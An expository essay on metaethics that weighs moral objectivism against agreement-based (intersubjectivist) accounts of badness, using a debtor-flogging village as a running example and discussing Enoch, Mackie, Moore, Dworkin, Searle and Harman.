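# Is something bad objectively, or because people agree that it is? The two views and the evidence each needs

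## What it means to call something bad objectively or by agreement

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks whether any moral claims are true, what makes them true and how anyone could know, while ethics proper asks which acts are good or bad. One of the oldest disputes in metaethics is about where moral standards come from. In Plato's *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* retells it, Glaucon treats justice as a human invention. On his view, people do well to make and enforce rules because they cannot reliably get their own way and are often at the mercy of others. Socrates thinks that justice was not invented and that it supplies eternal standards for judging whatever rules people make. Objectivists agree with Socrates on this point, and intersubjectivists more or less agree with Glaucon.

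A village might flog debtors in public with nearly everyone's approval. If a visitor says the flogging is bad and a villager says it isn't, they may still agree on every ordinary fact, including the number of strokes and how much they hurt. If either is right, something must make the visitor's claim true or false, and objectivists and intersubjectivists disagree about what that is.

### Carbon and price

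The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses a diamond to illustrate the difference between objective facts and facts that depend on what people think. A diamond worth $1,000 would still be made of carbon even if everyone believed it wasn't, but it would be worth $2,000 if everyone came to think it was.

The diamond's price depends on what many people are prepared to pay and accept, so no single buyer sets it. Someone who expects to get the diamond for $50 is mistaken, just like someone who takes it for glass. Whether Anna finds the diamond beautiful, however, depends on Anna alone. It is an objective fact that the diamond is made of carbon, while Anna's liking for it is subjective and its price is intersubjective, which means that it depends on people jointly.

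*The Many Moral Realisms* (Sayre-McCord, 1986) draws the same distinctions more formally, using truth-conditions, which are what has to be the case for a claim to be true. Subjectivist truth-conditions must refer to an individual, intersubjectivist ones must refer to the capacities, conventions or practices of groups, and objectivist ones need not mention people at all. Sayre-McCord thought reports of pain were plausibly subjectivist, claims about what is legal intersubjectivist, and claims about electrons or mountains objectivist. Laws are real even though people made them, and lawyers can know what the law is. An intersubjectivist about badness can likewise believe in moral facts and moral knowledge.

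Moral objectivism is the view that some things are bad and that their badness does not ultimately depend on anyone's moral attitudes or practices. Intersubjectivism is a family of views on which badness depends on attitudes people share or on the standing they grant one another. On the simplest of these, the actual-agreement account, something is bad relative to a community when that community actually accepts a standard condemning it. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict came close to this view in a 1934 passage that Sayre-McCord quotes, where she called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

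Other intersubjectivists hold a conditional-agreement account, on which agreement or recognition counts only if it meets set conditions, such as full information or mutual respect. Many contractarians, who derive moral principles from an imagined contract, take this view, since they ask what suitably idealised people would agree to. So does Paul Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, though he emphasises relationships more than contracts. He argues that morality gets its authority from the authority people grant one another to make claims, within relationships of mutual recognition and accountability. Christine Korsgaard also rejects the choice between "subjective" and "objective" and calls values intersubjective, because they rest on the structure of personal relations.

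### Why "mind-independent" needs care

Philosophers often state objectivism as the claim that badness is mind-independent. Taken literally, that would make the view absurd, because flogging hurts only creatures with minds, and whether an act was cruel usually depends on what the person doing it intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism surveys theories from utilitarianism (the right act is the one that produces the most happiness) to Kant's ethics of the good will, and notes that it is hard to name a serious account of moral truth in which minds play no part.

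We can repair the definition by requiring that badness be independent of people's judgements, rather than of minds altogether. A pain exists only if someone feels it, but whether it is bad may not depend on anyone's opinion, including the sufferer's. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel put the objective judgement of pain this way: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." Sharon Rawlette, in a passage quoted by the blogger Stowell, says that on her view moral facts are not mind-independent, since they depend on whether people are in pleasure or pain. She still counts herself a realist, because a fact can depend on a mental state without depending on a judgement.

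The definition of objectivism includes the word "ultimately", which Julian also uses, for this reason. Suppose an objectivist thinks the flogging is bad because it hurts and humiliates the debtor. The hurt depends on the debtor's mind, and the humiliation depends partly on local practice, on what people in that village find shameful. The objectivist can accept both facts, because they also claim that hurting and humiliating someone without good reason is bad, and they think this further claim is true regardless of anyone's moral attitudes or practices.

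Some cases remain hard to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Tropman proposed in 2018 that a thing's badness is objective if it does not depend only on what some actual or hypothetical agent believes or feels about its being bad, or on whether that agent likes or dislikes the thing. Utilitarianism passes her test because it makes an act's rightness depend on how the act compares with the alternatives, as well as on anyone's happiness. But the view that pain is bad simply because the person in pain dislikes it seems to fail Tropman's test, since the badness depends only on a dislike, and to pass Julian's, since disliking a sensation is not a moral attitude.

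Hypothetical attitudes cause similar trouble. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Terence Cuneo calls a fact stance-independent, roughly, if a full account of it can leave out all attitudes, including hypothetical ones. The book chapter *The Truth that Pain is Bad* defends the badness of pain as a stance-independent fact, yet it partly analyzes objective badness in terms of aversion. On this analysis, a thing is objectively bad if everyone who was in touch with it would be averse to it. This is compatible with Cuneo's definition if the aversion reveals the badness, but not if the badness consists in the aversion.

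### Ground and evidence

This difference between what reveals a fact and what the fact consists in matters for the whole dispute. The ground of a claim is what makes it true, while evidence gives us reason to believe it. If a jeweller tests a stone by how well it conducts heat, the reading is evidence that the stone is diamond, and the ground is the carbon it is made of. Last month's sales are evidence of the price, but the ground of the price is what buyers and sellers will now accept.

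If almost everyone in a village votes in favour of flogging, the actual-agreement account holds that the vote comes close to showing the ground itself, because what the village accepts settles the matter. For an objectivist, the vote cannot be the ground, but it can be evidence if the villagers are good judges of such things. It is poor evidence if they all learned their opinion from the same two moneylenders. *Mind independence versus mind nongroundedness* (*Ethics*, 2021) distinguishes two versions of objectivism, one on which moral standards have no ground in any mind and one on which they hold independently of any mind. The definition above fits the first, since it concerns what badness ultimately rests on.

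Each view therefore needs different evidence. Applying the actual-agreement account requires finding out what a community accepts, through fieldwork and surveys, but these can't show whether acceptance is the right ground for calling something bad. Conditional accounts need evidence about what people *would* accept in circumstances that may never have occurred. Objectivists have a harder time explaining how we can know moral facts. If those facts don't depend on what we think, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we could all be wrong about them, so it is hard to have both objective morality and a guarantee that we can know it. Philosophers also disagree about who has the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons before others need to accept a claim or give up its rival.

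### Relativism, absolutism and the word "realism"

Objectivism and relativism answer different questions, though people often treat them as opposites. Relativism is the view that moral claims are true only relative to some group or standard. Its opposite is absolutism, the view that they are true or false without reference to any group or standard. Neither view specifies what makes something bad.

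The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that different moral values and duties hold for different social castes, and that the universe is simply like that, whatever anyone thinks of it. This person is both an objectivist and a relativist, but the view counts as relativist only if "this is wrong" has no truth-value until one says for which caste. If a single universal principle assigns each caste its duties, much as one principle might give doctors duties that plumbers lack, the view is absolutist.

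The reverse combination, absolutism without objectivism, is easier to find. Ronald Milo held that the choices of a hypothetical group of idealised rational contractors determine the moral facts. Those facts are the same for everybody, so Milo was an absolutist, but they depend on what the contractors would choose, so he was not an objectivist. In this report's terms, his view is a conditional-agreement account. Actual-agreement accounts are relativist, because they make a thing bad relative to a community's standards, and those standards differ between communities.

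Philosophers use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines "objectivism" to include both absolute moral truth and the claim that reasonable, well-informed people can sometimes justify their moral beliefs. By that definition, the believer in castes is not an objectivist. Roderick Firth identified moral properties with what an all-knowing, dispassionate observer would approve or disapprove of. He called his theory objectivist because it does not require such an observer to exist. Jeroen Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017) defends a kind of objectivity that arises from our attitudes, provided the resulting judgements hold from every standpoint.

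Philosophers use "realism" even less consistently. For Sayre-McCord, a moral realist believes only that moral claims, taken literally, are true or false and that some are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses the same core definition and treats independence from human thought as a further condition that some accounts add. Kagan observes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that, on this usage, even someone who thinks a society's code fixes the moral facts would seem to count as a realist. Many other philosophers reserve the word for people who think those facts are objective. Julian avoids it because it suggests that morality could be real only if it were independent of our thoughts about it. That is a good reason, so from here on this report uses "realism" only where an author's own argument does, and "objectivism" keeps the meaning set out above.

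### The village under each view

Some philosophers reject both answers. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but that no such facts exist, so none of the claims is true. An error theorist therefore denies that the flogging is morally wrong and also denies that it is morally permissible.

Expressivists hold that moral claims mainly express attitudes and do not describe facts. In A. J. Ayer's early version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the visitor who calls the flogging wrong is doing something like saying "Flogging!" in a disapproving tone.

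An objectivist looks at the flogging and its effects, such as the pain and humiliation, and at whether the debtor could have paid. If these make the flogging bad, it is bad even if the village approves, so the whole village can be mistaken. But objectivism alone does not imply that flogging is bad. An objectivist who believed that people who break their promises deserve a whipping could think the practice right, and think it would stay right even if the village turned against it.

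On the actual-agreement account, if the village accepts no standard that condemns flogging debtors, the flogging is not bad for that village, though it may be bad for the visitor's community. But a village can approve of a practice that violates a standard it accepts. Suppose the villagers also hold that nobody should suffer for bad luck, and most of the debtors have lost a harvest to hail. Sayre-McCord describes a version of intersubjectivism on which a moral principle is correct if it belongs to the best coherent justification of the practices and principles a community happens to embrace. On that version, the flogging might be bad by the village's own commitments even though the villagers approve of it.

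On conditional-agreement accounts, the villagers' present approval of flogging counts only if it meets certain conditions. The villagers may believe that flogging makes people repay, and might drop the practice if they learned that it does not. The debtors may have had no say, or may have gone along because objecting was dangerous. Accounts differ on which of these things matter. Suppose the approval would survive full information but not a discussion in which debtors had an equal voice. Then the flogging is not bad on an account that requires only full information, but it may be bad on one that also requires an equal voice.

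## Why objectivists say that agreement is not enough

Objectivists accept that people need shared rules to live together, and that a village may have good reasons for keeping the rules it has. But they deny that the village could make flogging all right by accepting it. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch asks whether something would still be true if our practices and beliefs were different, the same question that distinguishes a diamond's carbon from its price. Smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks that gender-based discrimination would likewise be just as wrong in a society where everyone approved of it, and that this is why we would want that society to change.

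The clearest case for objectivists is the moral reformer. Suppose a villager comes to think that flogging debtors is bad while her village still accepts no standard that condemns it. On the actual-agreement account, she is mistaken about what is bad in that village. If she later persuades everyone, flogging becomes bad there because they now agree with her. Objectivists think this gets the order wrong, because flogging was bad all along and that gave her neighbours a reason to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about moral progress, which is hard to tell from mere change without an authoritative standard to measure it by.

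Enoch's question is a weaker objection to conditional-agreement accounts. If flogging is bad because well-informed villagers with an equal voice would reject it, it is still bad even if the actual villagers approve of it. Enoch also concedes that tests of this kind, including how moral argument feels from the inside, show only that people mean their moral claims to be objective. Many religious people would say that their doctrines would remain true if they stopped believing them, but that doesn't make the doctrines true.

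### Enoch's argument from disagreement

Enoch makes a more ambitious argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He starts from the moral question of how people ought to treat each other when they disagree, and draws a conclusion about what morality is.

Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. Enoch thinks they should toss a coin or find some other impartial solution. He thinks it would be wrong for either to insist, since that would mean treating a preference as more important just because it was their own. He calls this principle Impartiality. Now suppose two people have to agree on what to do together, and one of the options would cause dogs serious pain. One person thinks hurting dogs is wrong and the other doesn't. Enoch says the person who thinks it is wrong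 may insist, and make sure that the dogs aren't harmed.

Disputes about ordinary facts seem to work like the dispute about the dogs. *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, by Kate Manne and David Sobel, sets out the argument in order to criticise it. They imagine two people on their way to grandmother's house. If one knows the way and the other is wrong about it, the one who knows need not toss a coin to choose the road.

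The argument, slightly simplified, goes as follows:

1. When people who have to act together clash only because their preferences differ, they should settle the matter impartially, and neither may simply insist.
2. In some moral clashes, one party may insist.
3. If badness depended on our attitudes, a moral clash would at bottom be a clash of preferences, and neither party could insist.
4. So badness does not depend on our attitudes.

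Enoch qualifies his premises. He allows that Impartiality has exceptions, that it might even be the exception itself, and that he can't say exactly where it holds. Neil Sinclair (2014) notes in *On Standing One's Ground* that Enoch also excludes disputes in which disagreement alone should shake one's confidence, and those in which standing firm would have seriously bad consequences. Enoch offers the argument against expressivism and against theories that make moral truth depend on our responses, but not as a proof that there are any moral truths.

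The third premise fits crude subjectivism, the view that "that's wrong" means something like "I dislike it", better than it fits intersubjectivism. On the actual-agreement account, two villagers who disagree about flogging disagree about a matter of fact, namely what the village's standards condemn, so whoever is right may insist. But if the visitor's people condemn flogging and the villagers accept it, each side is right relative to its own standard. Enoch argues that if my reactions explain the moral truths, and other people's reactions matter as much as mine, then I may not simply insist. If the same reasoning applies to communities, it seems that the visitor and the villagers ought to toss a coin to decide whether to flog the debtor.

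Julian thinks that Enoch is arguing in a circle. He starts from Enoch's confession that he suspects he holds his view less because of abstract arguments than because he feels that nothing short of a fairly strong realism would justify taking morality seriously. Julian replies that anyone who thinks one should stand firm in a moral dispute already takes morality seriously. If only objectivism could justify taking morality seriously, then anyone who uses that premise to argue for objectivism has assumed it from the start. Julian compares Enoch to a lover who believes in soul mates because nothing less would justify taking love seriously.

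This doesn't apply to the argument in the 2011 book, though it may apply to the confession. Julian attributes to Enoch the claim that it is wrong *not* to stand one's ground in a moral dispute. Enoch's second premise is weaker, since it requires only that standing firm is sometimes permissible. Sinclair, who defends expressivism against Enoch, accepts this premise because he shares the intuition about the dogs. So a person can accept it without already being an objectivist.

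Julian's comparison points to a different fault. Suppose the lover argues that love matters only if there are soul mates, that love does matter, and that there must therefore be soul mates. The reasoning is valid, but the first step is wrong because love can matter without soul mates. The corresponding step in Enoch's argument is the third premise, and his critics have stronger objections to it.

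Manne and Sobel doubt that the difference between preferences and moral views explains when we may insist on our own way. If I own two watches and want to keep both, I don't owe you one just because you want it. If you would like more stars in the sky and I like it as it is, I am under no pressure to become indifferent. Enoch replies that the pressure to be impartial is always there, but stronger considerations often mask it. Manne and Sobel find no argument for this, and in the case of the stars it is hard to believe.

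Manne and Sobel also vary Enoch's examples. In one variation, two friends are planning an afternoon of volunteering. One thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, and the other thinks it morally better to help teach tennis to troubled young people. Their moral disagreement is minor, and insisting seems as unreasonable as it did when they merely wanted different things. In another, one friend wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog and the other would rather play tennis. They may not disagree about morality, since the first may agree that torturing dogs is wrong and want to do it for that very reason. The second should still refuse to toss a coin to settle it. Manne and Sobel suggest that we may insist when it is particularly important that we get our way, whatever kind of disagreement is involved.

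In a related explanation, Sinclair argues that moral attitudes are often concerns that we endorse on reflection, resist giving up, regard as very important and hope others will come to share. They differ psychologically from a wish to play tennis. He illustrates such concerns with two nations that claim the same small river island, which is central to the national story of both. Each may refuse to toss a coin for it, even though no fact settles which has the better claim.

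Sinclair's explanation seems to let too many people stand firm to account for everything in Enoch's example. It allows both nations to do so, and by the same reasoning it might allow someone with a settled and heartfelt conviction that dogs' pain doesn't matter to do so too. On Manne and Sobel's explanation, only one side may insist, because sparing the dog is important and hurting it isn't. But this importance can't just be importance to one of the parties, and Manne and Sobel leave open whether every opponent of objectivism can account for it. An intersubjectivist might say that it comes from a shared standard, and that people who share a standard condemning cruelty need not weigh a taste for cruelty against other tastes. On that view, the visitor can refuse the coin toss. Enoch's argument therefore counts against treating moral views as mere preferences, but it doesn't show that the dog's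 pain would matter independently of any shared standard.

To show that agreement is not enough, objectivists have to say what makes something bad. Some say natural facts do, some say moral facts that can't be reduced to any other kind of fact, and some say God. Others think badness needs no basis outside moral reasoning.

### Natural facts and the open question

Naturalists in ethics hold that moral facts are natural facts, which the sciences can study or which at least fit with the sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton among them. Very roughly, Railton holds that the right act is the one that best serves everyone's interests, counted equally. He takes a person's interests to be what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Boyd took goodness to be a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support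 one another, such as friendship and cooperation. The badness of flogging might then consist in the damage it does to people's interests, and a village could be wrong about it just as it could be wrong about whether its well was clean.

Evidence for such a view would have to show how much flogging harms debtors and whether it makes them repay, which doctors and economists could find out. But it would also have to show that badness *is* harm of this kind, and G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that nobody could show badness to be any natural property.

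Moore's argument is known as the open question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", anyone who understood both words could no more wonder whether a pleasant thing was good than whether a triangle had three sides. But a villager who enjoys watching the floggings can sensibly ask whether her enjoyment is a good thing, and her question doesn't show that she misunderstands the word "good". Moore thought the question would stay open whatever natural property replaced pleasure, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

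Moore's argument also applies to defining "good" as "conforms to the rules in force in our society", which is close to the actual-agreement account. A villager may know that flogging debtors conforms to the village's rules and still ask whether it is good. If the argument works, it therefore works against the actual-agreement account as well as the view that goodness is pleasure.

But many philosophers no longer think Moore's argument works. Water is H2O, yet people who understood the word "water" could sensibly ask whether it was, and chemists had to investigate to find out. In the same way, goodness might be some natural property even if we can't discover this from the meanings of the words. Other philosophers, including Frank Jackson and Stephen Finlay, defend definitions of moral terms in natural ones and say that a correct definition need not be obvious, even to competent speakers. Intersubjectivists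 can use both replies. They can say that being bad just is violating the rules in force, whatever the words mean, so a naturalist who answers Moore with the water example can't then use Moore's argument against them.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1992 that "good" does not work like "water". Hilary Putnam had imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, and it seems natural to say that the people there use "water" for something else. Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet where people use "good" as we do, to recommend and to guide action, but a different natural property governs how they apply it. They thought we would see ourselves as disagreeing with these people about what is good. If they are right, the comparison with water shows only that Moore argued too quickly, and does not support identifying goodness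 with any particular natural property.

It is also unclear what would support moral claims in the way that chemistry supports claims about substances. Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, compares the claim that heat is molecular motion with the claim that rightness is the same property as maximising happiness. Experiments support the claim about heat, but he argues that the claim about rightness rests on utilitarianism, a moral theory that needs moral arguments. We cannot decide whether to accept utilitarianism by measuring the harm that flogging does.

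### Irreducible moral facts and Mackie's objection

Moore thought that goodness was a property of its own kind. Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau defend modern versions of this idea, and Enoch calls his Robust Realism. He holds that, in addition to all the natural facts, there are facts about what is good and what we ought to do, and that our moral claims represent them.

Anyone who believes in irreducible moral facts has to explain how they are connected to natural ones. Two floggings alike in every natural respect could hardly differ in badness, but if badness is something beyond their natural features, it isn't obvious why they couldn't. Believers in such facts also have to explain how we find out about them, since nobody can observe badness with an instrument. Some point to mathematics and logic, where we seem to learn a great deal without observation. Others compare moral inquiry to building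 a scientific theory, because we test moral principles against judgements about particular cases and revise whichever fits worse.

This second method can expose bad moral reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the facts are irreducible, because an intersubjectivist could also use it to work out what a community's own standards imply. Enoch separately argues that we need irreducible truths when we deliberate. *Robust realism* (2026), a course handout on his work, lists this and the argument from disagreement as his two main positive arguments.

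J. L. Mackie thought that objective values do not exist. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he argued that they would have to be very strange entities, an objection known as the argument from queerness. They would be *objectively prescriptive*, meaning that they would require people to act in certain ways regardless of what anyone wanted, and that anyone who recognised them would feel moved to act. Mackie knew of nothing else like that. He also argued that we would need a special faculty to detect such values, and that we have no reason to think we possess one. He concluded that moral claims are mistaken whenever they imply that objective values exist.

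Part of Mackie's complaint concerns the tie between moral beliefs and motivation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with the example of pain. If someone sincerely says that the next injection will hurt but has no inclination to avoid it, we wonder whether they understand what they are saying. So beliefs about pain also seem to be tied to motivation, but nobody infers that pain is unreal.

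The part about authority is harder to answer, because objective values, as Mackie describes them, would bind even a person who didn't care about them. Objectivists point out that norms of belief have the same feature. Someone with overwhelming evidence that a bridge is unsafe ought to believe that it is unsafe, even if she would rather not. We can't detect this "ought" with an instrument either. Mackie's argument depends on such a norm, because he asks readers to give up a belief on the ground that they have no good reason to hold it. If this kind of strangeness were enough to rule out objective values, it would also rule out the norm his argument depends on.

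This answer blocks a quick dismissal of objective values, but it depends on treating norms of belief as objective, which Mackie's sympathisers can refuse to do. Julian suspects that norms of belief depend on minds too, although he isn't confident that they are intersubjective in the way he takes morality to be. One might also think that norms of belief come from the purpose of believing, which is to get things right, and that action has no single purpose from which moral norms could come in the same way. An objectivist would then have to defend the objectivity of both kinds of norm. Even if Mackie's objection succeeds, it doesn't refute intersubjectivism, because a village's standards, like its laws, can govern what its members do without being mysterious.

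### God or no foundation

William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, thinks that objective morality needs God. According to *A Debate On God and Morality Book Review*, he holds that God's commands explain what we are obliged to do and God's nature explains what is good. Roughly, a thing is good if it resembles God's nature in the relevant way. The appeal to God's nature matters for whether the view is objectivist, because it avoids resting goodness on an attitude. If flogging were bad only because God disapproved of it, its badness would rest on someone's moral attitude, though not a human one.

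Erik Wielenberg agrees with Craig that there are objective ethical facts but denies that they need an external foundation (*In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism*, 2009). He holds that they can't be reduced to natural or supernatural facts. Craig calls this a "shopping list" approach. According to Wielenberg, Craig means at least that it accepts objective moral truths that nothing grounds. Craig also says that it requires extravagant metaphysics because it treats moral values as abstract objects (Reasonable Faith, *Moral Debate With Erik Wielenberg, Part Two*, 2018).

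But Craig's explanation has to end somewhere too. If we ask why resembling God's nature makes a thing good, the answer will be either a further moral claim or that it simply does. Similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nothing about what we ought to do follows from a powerful being's command unless we also assume that we owe that being obedience. It makes the same point about the norms in force in a community. A village's rules don't show what the villagers ought to do unless they ought to follow those rules.

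When Craig pressed Wielenberg for an argument, Wielenberg replied that his has the same structure as Craig's. Craig argues that God provides the best account of objective moral facts. Wielenberg, as quoted in Reasonable Faith's *Highlights from Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part Two*, argues that his irreducible entities provide the best account of objective moral duties. Both therefore assume that some duties are objective, which intersubjectivists doubt. Independent evidence that God exists would help Craig, but he would still need to show that goodness consists in resembling God. Wielenberg would need to show that we have duties that shared standards can't explain.

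### Objectivity as a moral claim

Dworkin thought that this search for a ground rested on the mistaken assumption that moral claims could be objectively true only if the universe contained special moral particles, which he mockingly named "morons". People who think abortion is wrong defend that opinion by saying that it destroys an innocent human life, not by mentioning particles or a realm of moral facts. Their opponents dispute that argument or raise other moral considerations. T. M. Scanlon takes a related view in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He holds that fields such as mathematics and reasons for action have their own standards for settling their questions, and that they need no further support from metaphysics as long as they don't conflict with what we know from other fields.

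Dworkin goes further and argues that the claim of objectivity is itself a moral claim. Suppose someone says that abortion is wrong, then adds that this is objectively true, not just a feeling, and would be true even if nobody thought so. Dworkin thinks the speaker is still doing ethics, and is repeating the original claim or making it more precise. Many philosophers would say instead that the speaker has moved from ethics to metaphysics. For Dworkin, calling abortion objectively wrong means that it is wrong for reasons that don't depend on anyone's reactions.

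In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Dworkin (2011) argues that nobody can deny moral objectivity from a neutral position outside morality. He imagines four people arguing about abortion. One says that it is always wrong, a second that it is sometimes a duty, and a third that it is up to the woman and not a moral matter. The fourth says that they are all mistaken because there are no values in the universe. Dworkin replies that if there are no moral duties, nobody has a duty not to have an abortion, so the fourth speaker has also taken a side.

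Dworkin makes a similar point against the view that wickedness consists in how people react, as the disgustingness of rotten eggs consists in the disgust they cause. On the simplest version of this view, genocide would stop being wicked if people stopped reacting to it with horror. A more careful version might tie wickedness to people's present reactions, so that later changes make no difference. But then genocide would not have been wicked if human feelings had evolved differently. Both results are controversial *moral* claims, so Dworkin thinks a theory that implies them has to answer moral objections. The objection applies directly to the actual-agreement account, since what people agree on can change, as their reactions can.

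For Dworkin, the evidence that something is objectively bad is ordinary moral argument. He thinks scepticism should rest on argument too. He doubts that wines can be "noble" because nobody has a good argument that they are, not because there are no nobility particles. He thinks we hold a moral conviction responsibly only if it fits with our other convictions and draws support from them. He does not claim that this proves the conviction true, and he accepts that two people might each have a perfectly coherent set of convictions and still disagree. An objectivist has to say that at least one of them is mistaken wherever they contradict each other, but Dworkin's test can't show which.

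Julian objects that Dworkin builds objectivity into his examples. In the version of the abortion argument that Julian discusses, the first speakers talk of reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants or thinks, so anyone who doubts objectivity will contradict them. Real people arguing about abortion talk about whether a fetus is a person, or about suffering, and could reply to the sceptic that they weren't taking a stand on the nature of moral facts. Dworkin also treats doubting objectivity as the same as denying it. Someone can think that abortion is sometimes required and that we lack good grounds for believing that morality is objective.

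Julian's best example is the Oxford comma, the comma before "and" at the end of a list. Some people argue passionately that it is always wrong to use one. Hardly any of them would say it is wrong regardless of everyone's attitudes, because people made the rules of grammar and can change them. Likewise, basketball players enforce the rule against travelling without thinking that it exists independently of the game. So someone who says "torture is always wrong" need not mean "torture is objectively wrong".

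The example succeeds against Dworkin's claim about meaning, but commas and torture still differ. If all writers changed their habits, using the comma would become correct, and nobody would mind admitting it. Few people would say that torture would become all right if everyone accepted it. Julian replies that Dworkin can't assume that morality is special, since that is the point in dispute. But he allows that a view about the nature of morality may affect which moral claims its holder can consistently accept, even if it isn't itself a moral view. This concession largely supports Dworkin's objection to the actual-agreement account. If the account implies that torture would be all right after a change in what people accept, then our confidence that it wouldn't be is some evidence against the account, whether we classify the account as ethics or as metaphysics. Its defenders have to explain that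 confidence or show that the account doesn't have this implication.

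## How a community's agreement could make something bad

Anthropology is a large part of why people today are drawn to the idea that what is bad in a society depends on what that society accepts. Ancient Greek philosophers knew that morals differ between peoples. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who gave up on objective morality more often became skeptics, who think nobody has moral knowledge, than relativists, who think each people's morality is true for that people. In 1906 the American sociologist William Graham Sumner proposed a form of relativism in *Folkways*. He argued that people get their notion of right from their group's customs, so they have no independent standard for judging those customs.

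Ruth Benedict, who called morality a term for socially approved habits, also argued in 1934 that "normal" and "good" are closely related ideas. She thought each society approves a small part of the range of possible human behaviour and comes to see that part as normal. In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), the Finnish philosopher and social scientist Edward Westermarck traced moral judgements to emotions of approval and disapproval, and argued that judgements with this source could not be objectively true. His theory is only partly intersubjectivist because the emotions belong to individuals, though he thought people learn much of what they approve of from the customs around them.

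In 1947, during the United Nations debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. Anthropologists have never all agreed with this, and the lack of proof doesn't establish relativism. If nobody can show that the visitor's values are better than the villagers', the reason may be that each side is right by its own standards, that the truth about flogging is hard to prove, or that nothing is good or bad. Relativists still have to explain how a village could make something bad by condemning it.

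### From accepted rules to moral authority

Social institutions are the best model for such an explanation. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle explains that a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept a rule, not because of anything in the paper itself. The rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C": notes from a certain issuer count as money in a certain country. A forged note isn't money even if every shopkeeper takes it, because it doesn't satisfy the rule that the shopkeepers accept. So people can create a kind of fact together and still be wrong about particular cases.

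Searle explains property in a similar way. He imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall crumbles until only a line of stones remains, which anyone could step over, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as a boundary. The stones now keep people out only because people accept that they may not cross without permission, and this acceptance has created rights and duties.

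Our villagers have done something similar with debts. They accept rules under which a mark in a moneylender's ledger counts as a debt, the debt entitles him to repayment, and a magistrate can order a flogging if he isn't repaid. If accepting rules can create debts and magistrates, perhaps it can create wrongs too, as in the actual-agreement account.

But someone who steps over the line of stones may have done nothing wrong, since the tribe may have stolen the land. Searle's theory explains how a rule against crossing can exist and what it requires. The actual-agreement account also has to explain why breaking such a rule is bad.

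In *Morality Here and There*, on LibreTexts, J. David Velleman, an American philosopher who defends relativism, illustrates this gap with a real case. An alleged murder victim's younger brother accused a Sherpa man of the killing, and a court flogged the accused, apparently crippling him for life. He still said he was innocent, so the court flogged both men together. When neither changed his story, they settled the matter with dice. The accused won two throws out of three, and the accuser had to give him a token gift. Velleman quotes an anthropologist who explains that Sherpa justice aims less at finding out what happened than at getting people to agree on a story, so that they can go on living side by side.

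Anyone, even an error theorist, can report that the Sherpa permitted the flogging. A relativist has to make the stronger claim that the flogging was permissible for the Sherpa. Stojanovic similarly warns in *Relativism* that a society may accept and even require female genital mutilation, but it takes further argument to show that any genuinely moral norms permit it.

The agreement view needs to show how a local standard can bind people without a universal moral rule behind it. One such rule would be that everyone ought to follow the rules of the place they are in, and something like it explains why drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France. But if the rule got its authority from agreement, it would bind only communities that had accepted it, and if it got its authority from anything else, at least one moral truth would not depend on agreement.

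### Harman's argument

Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, tried to show this. In 1975, in a passage reproduced on PhilArchive, he proposed that morality arises when a group reaches an implicit agreement about its members' relations with one another. The members need not be conscious of having agreed, as long as they share certain intentions about how to act. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), he argued for relativism as follows:

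1. A moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because she is ignorant of relevant non-moral facts, hasn't reasoned something through, or has some non-moral mental defect such as confusion or irrationality.
2. Some demands apply to one person while another rejects them without any fault of this kind, and the two share no deeper demand, and would share none if they were free of such faults, that could explain the difference.
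3. So different people can be subject to different moral demands, with no deeper moral demand on both of them to explain why.

Harman uses "accepting a demand" to mean intending to act on it. He supports the link between demands and acceptance by comparing morality with law. A law applies to everyone in its territory who meets certain conditions, even someone who has no reason to obey it. But Harman thinks that if a moral demand applies to someone, she has a compelling reason to comply. He takes this to mean that she could decide to comply by sound reasoning if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Since people reason about what to do from the intentions, desires and beliefs they already have, someone who starts from different ones might never reach that decision, however well she reasoned.

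William Frankena had suggested a way to resist this, which was that a moral demand might give someone a reason to *think* she ought to act without giving her a reason that could move her to act. Harman replied that nobody had offered evidence that "reason" is ambiguous in this way. He also thought the suggestion was circular, because to think one ought to do something is already to think one has reasons to do it. The connection between moral demands and motivation remains controversial, and some relativists, including David Wong, reject it.

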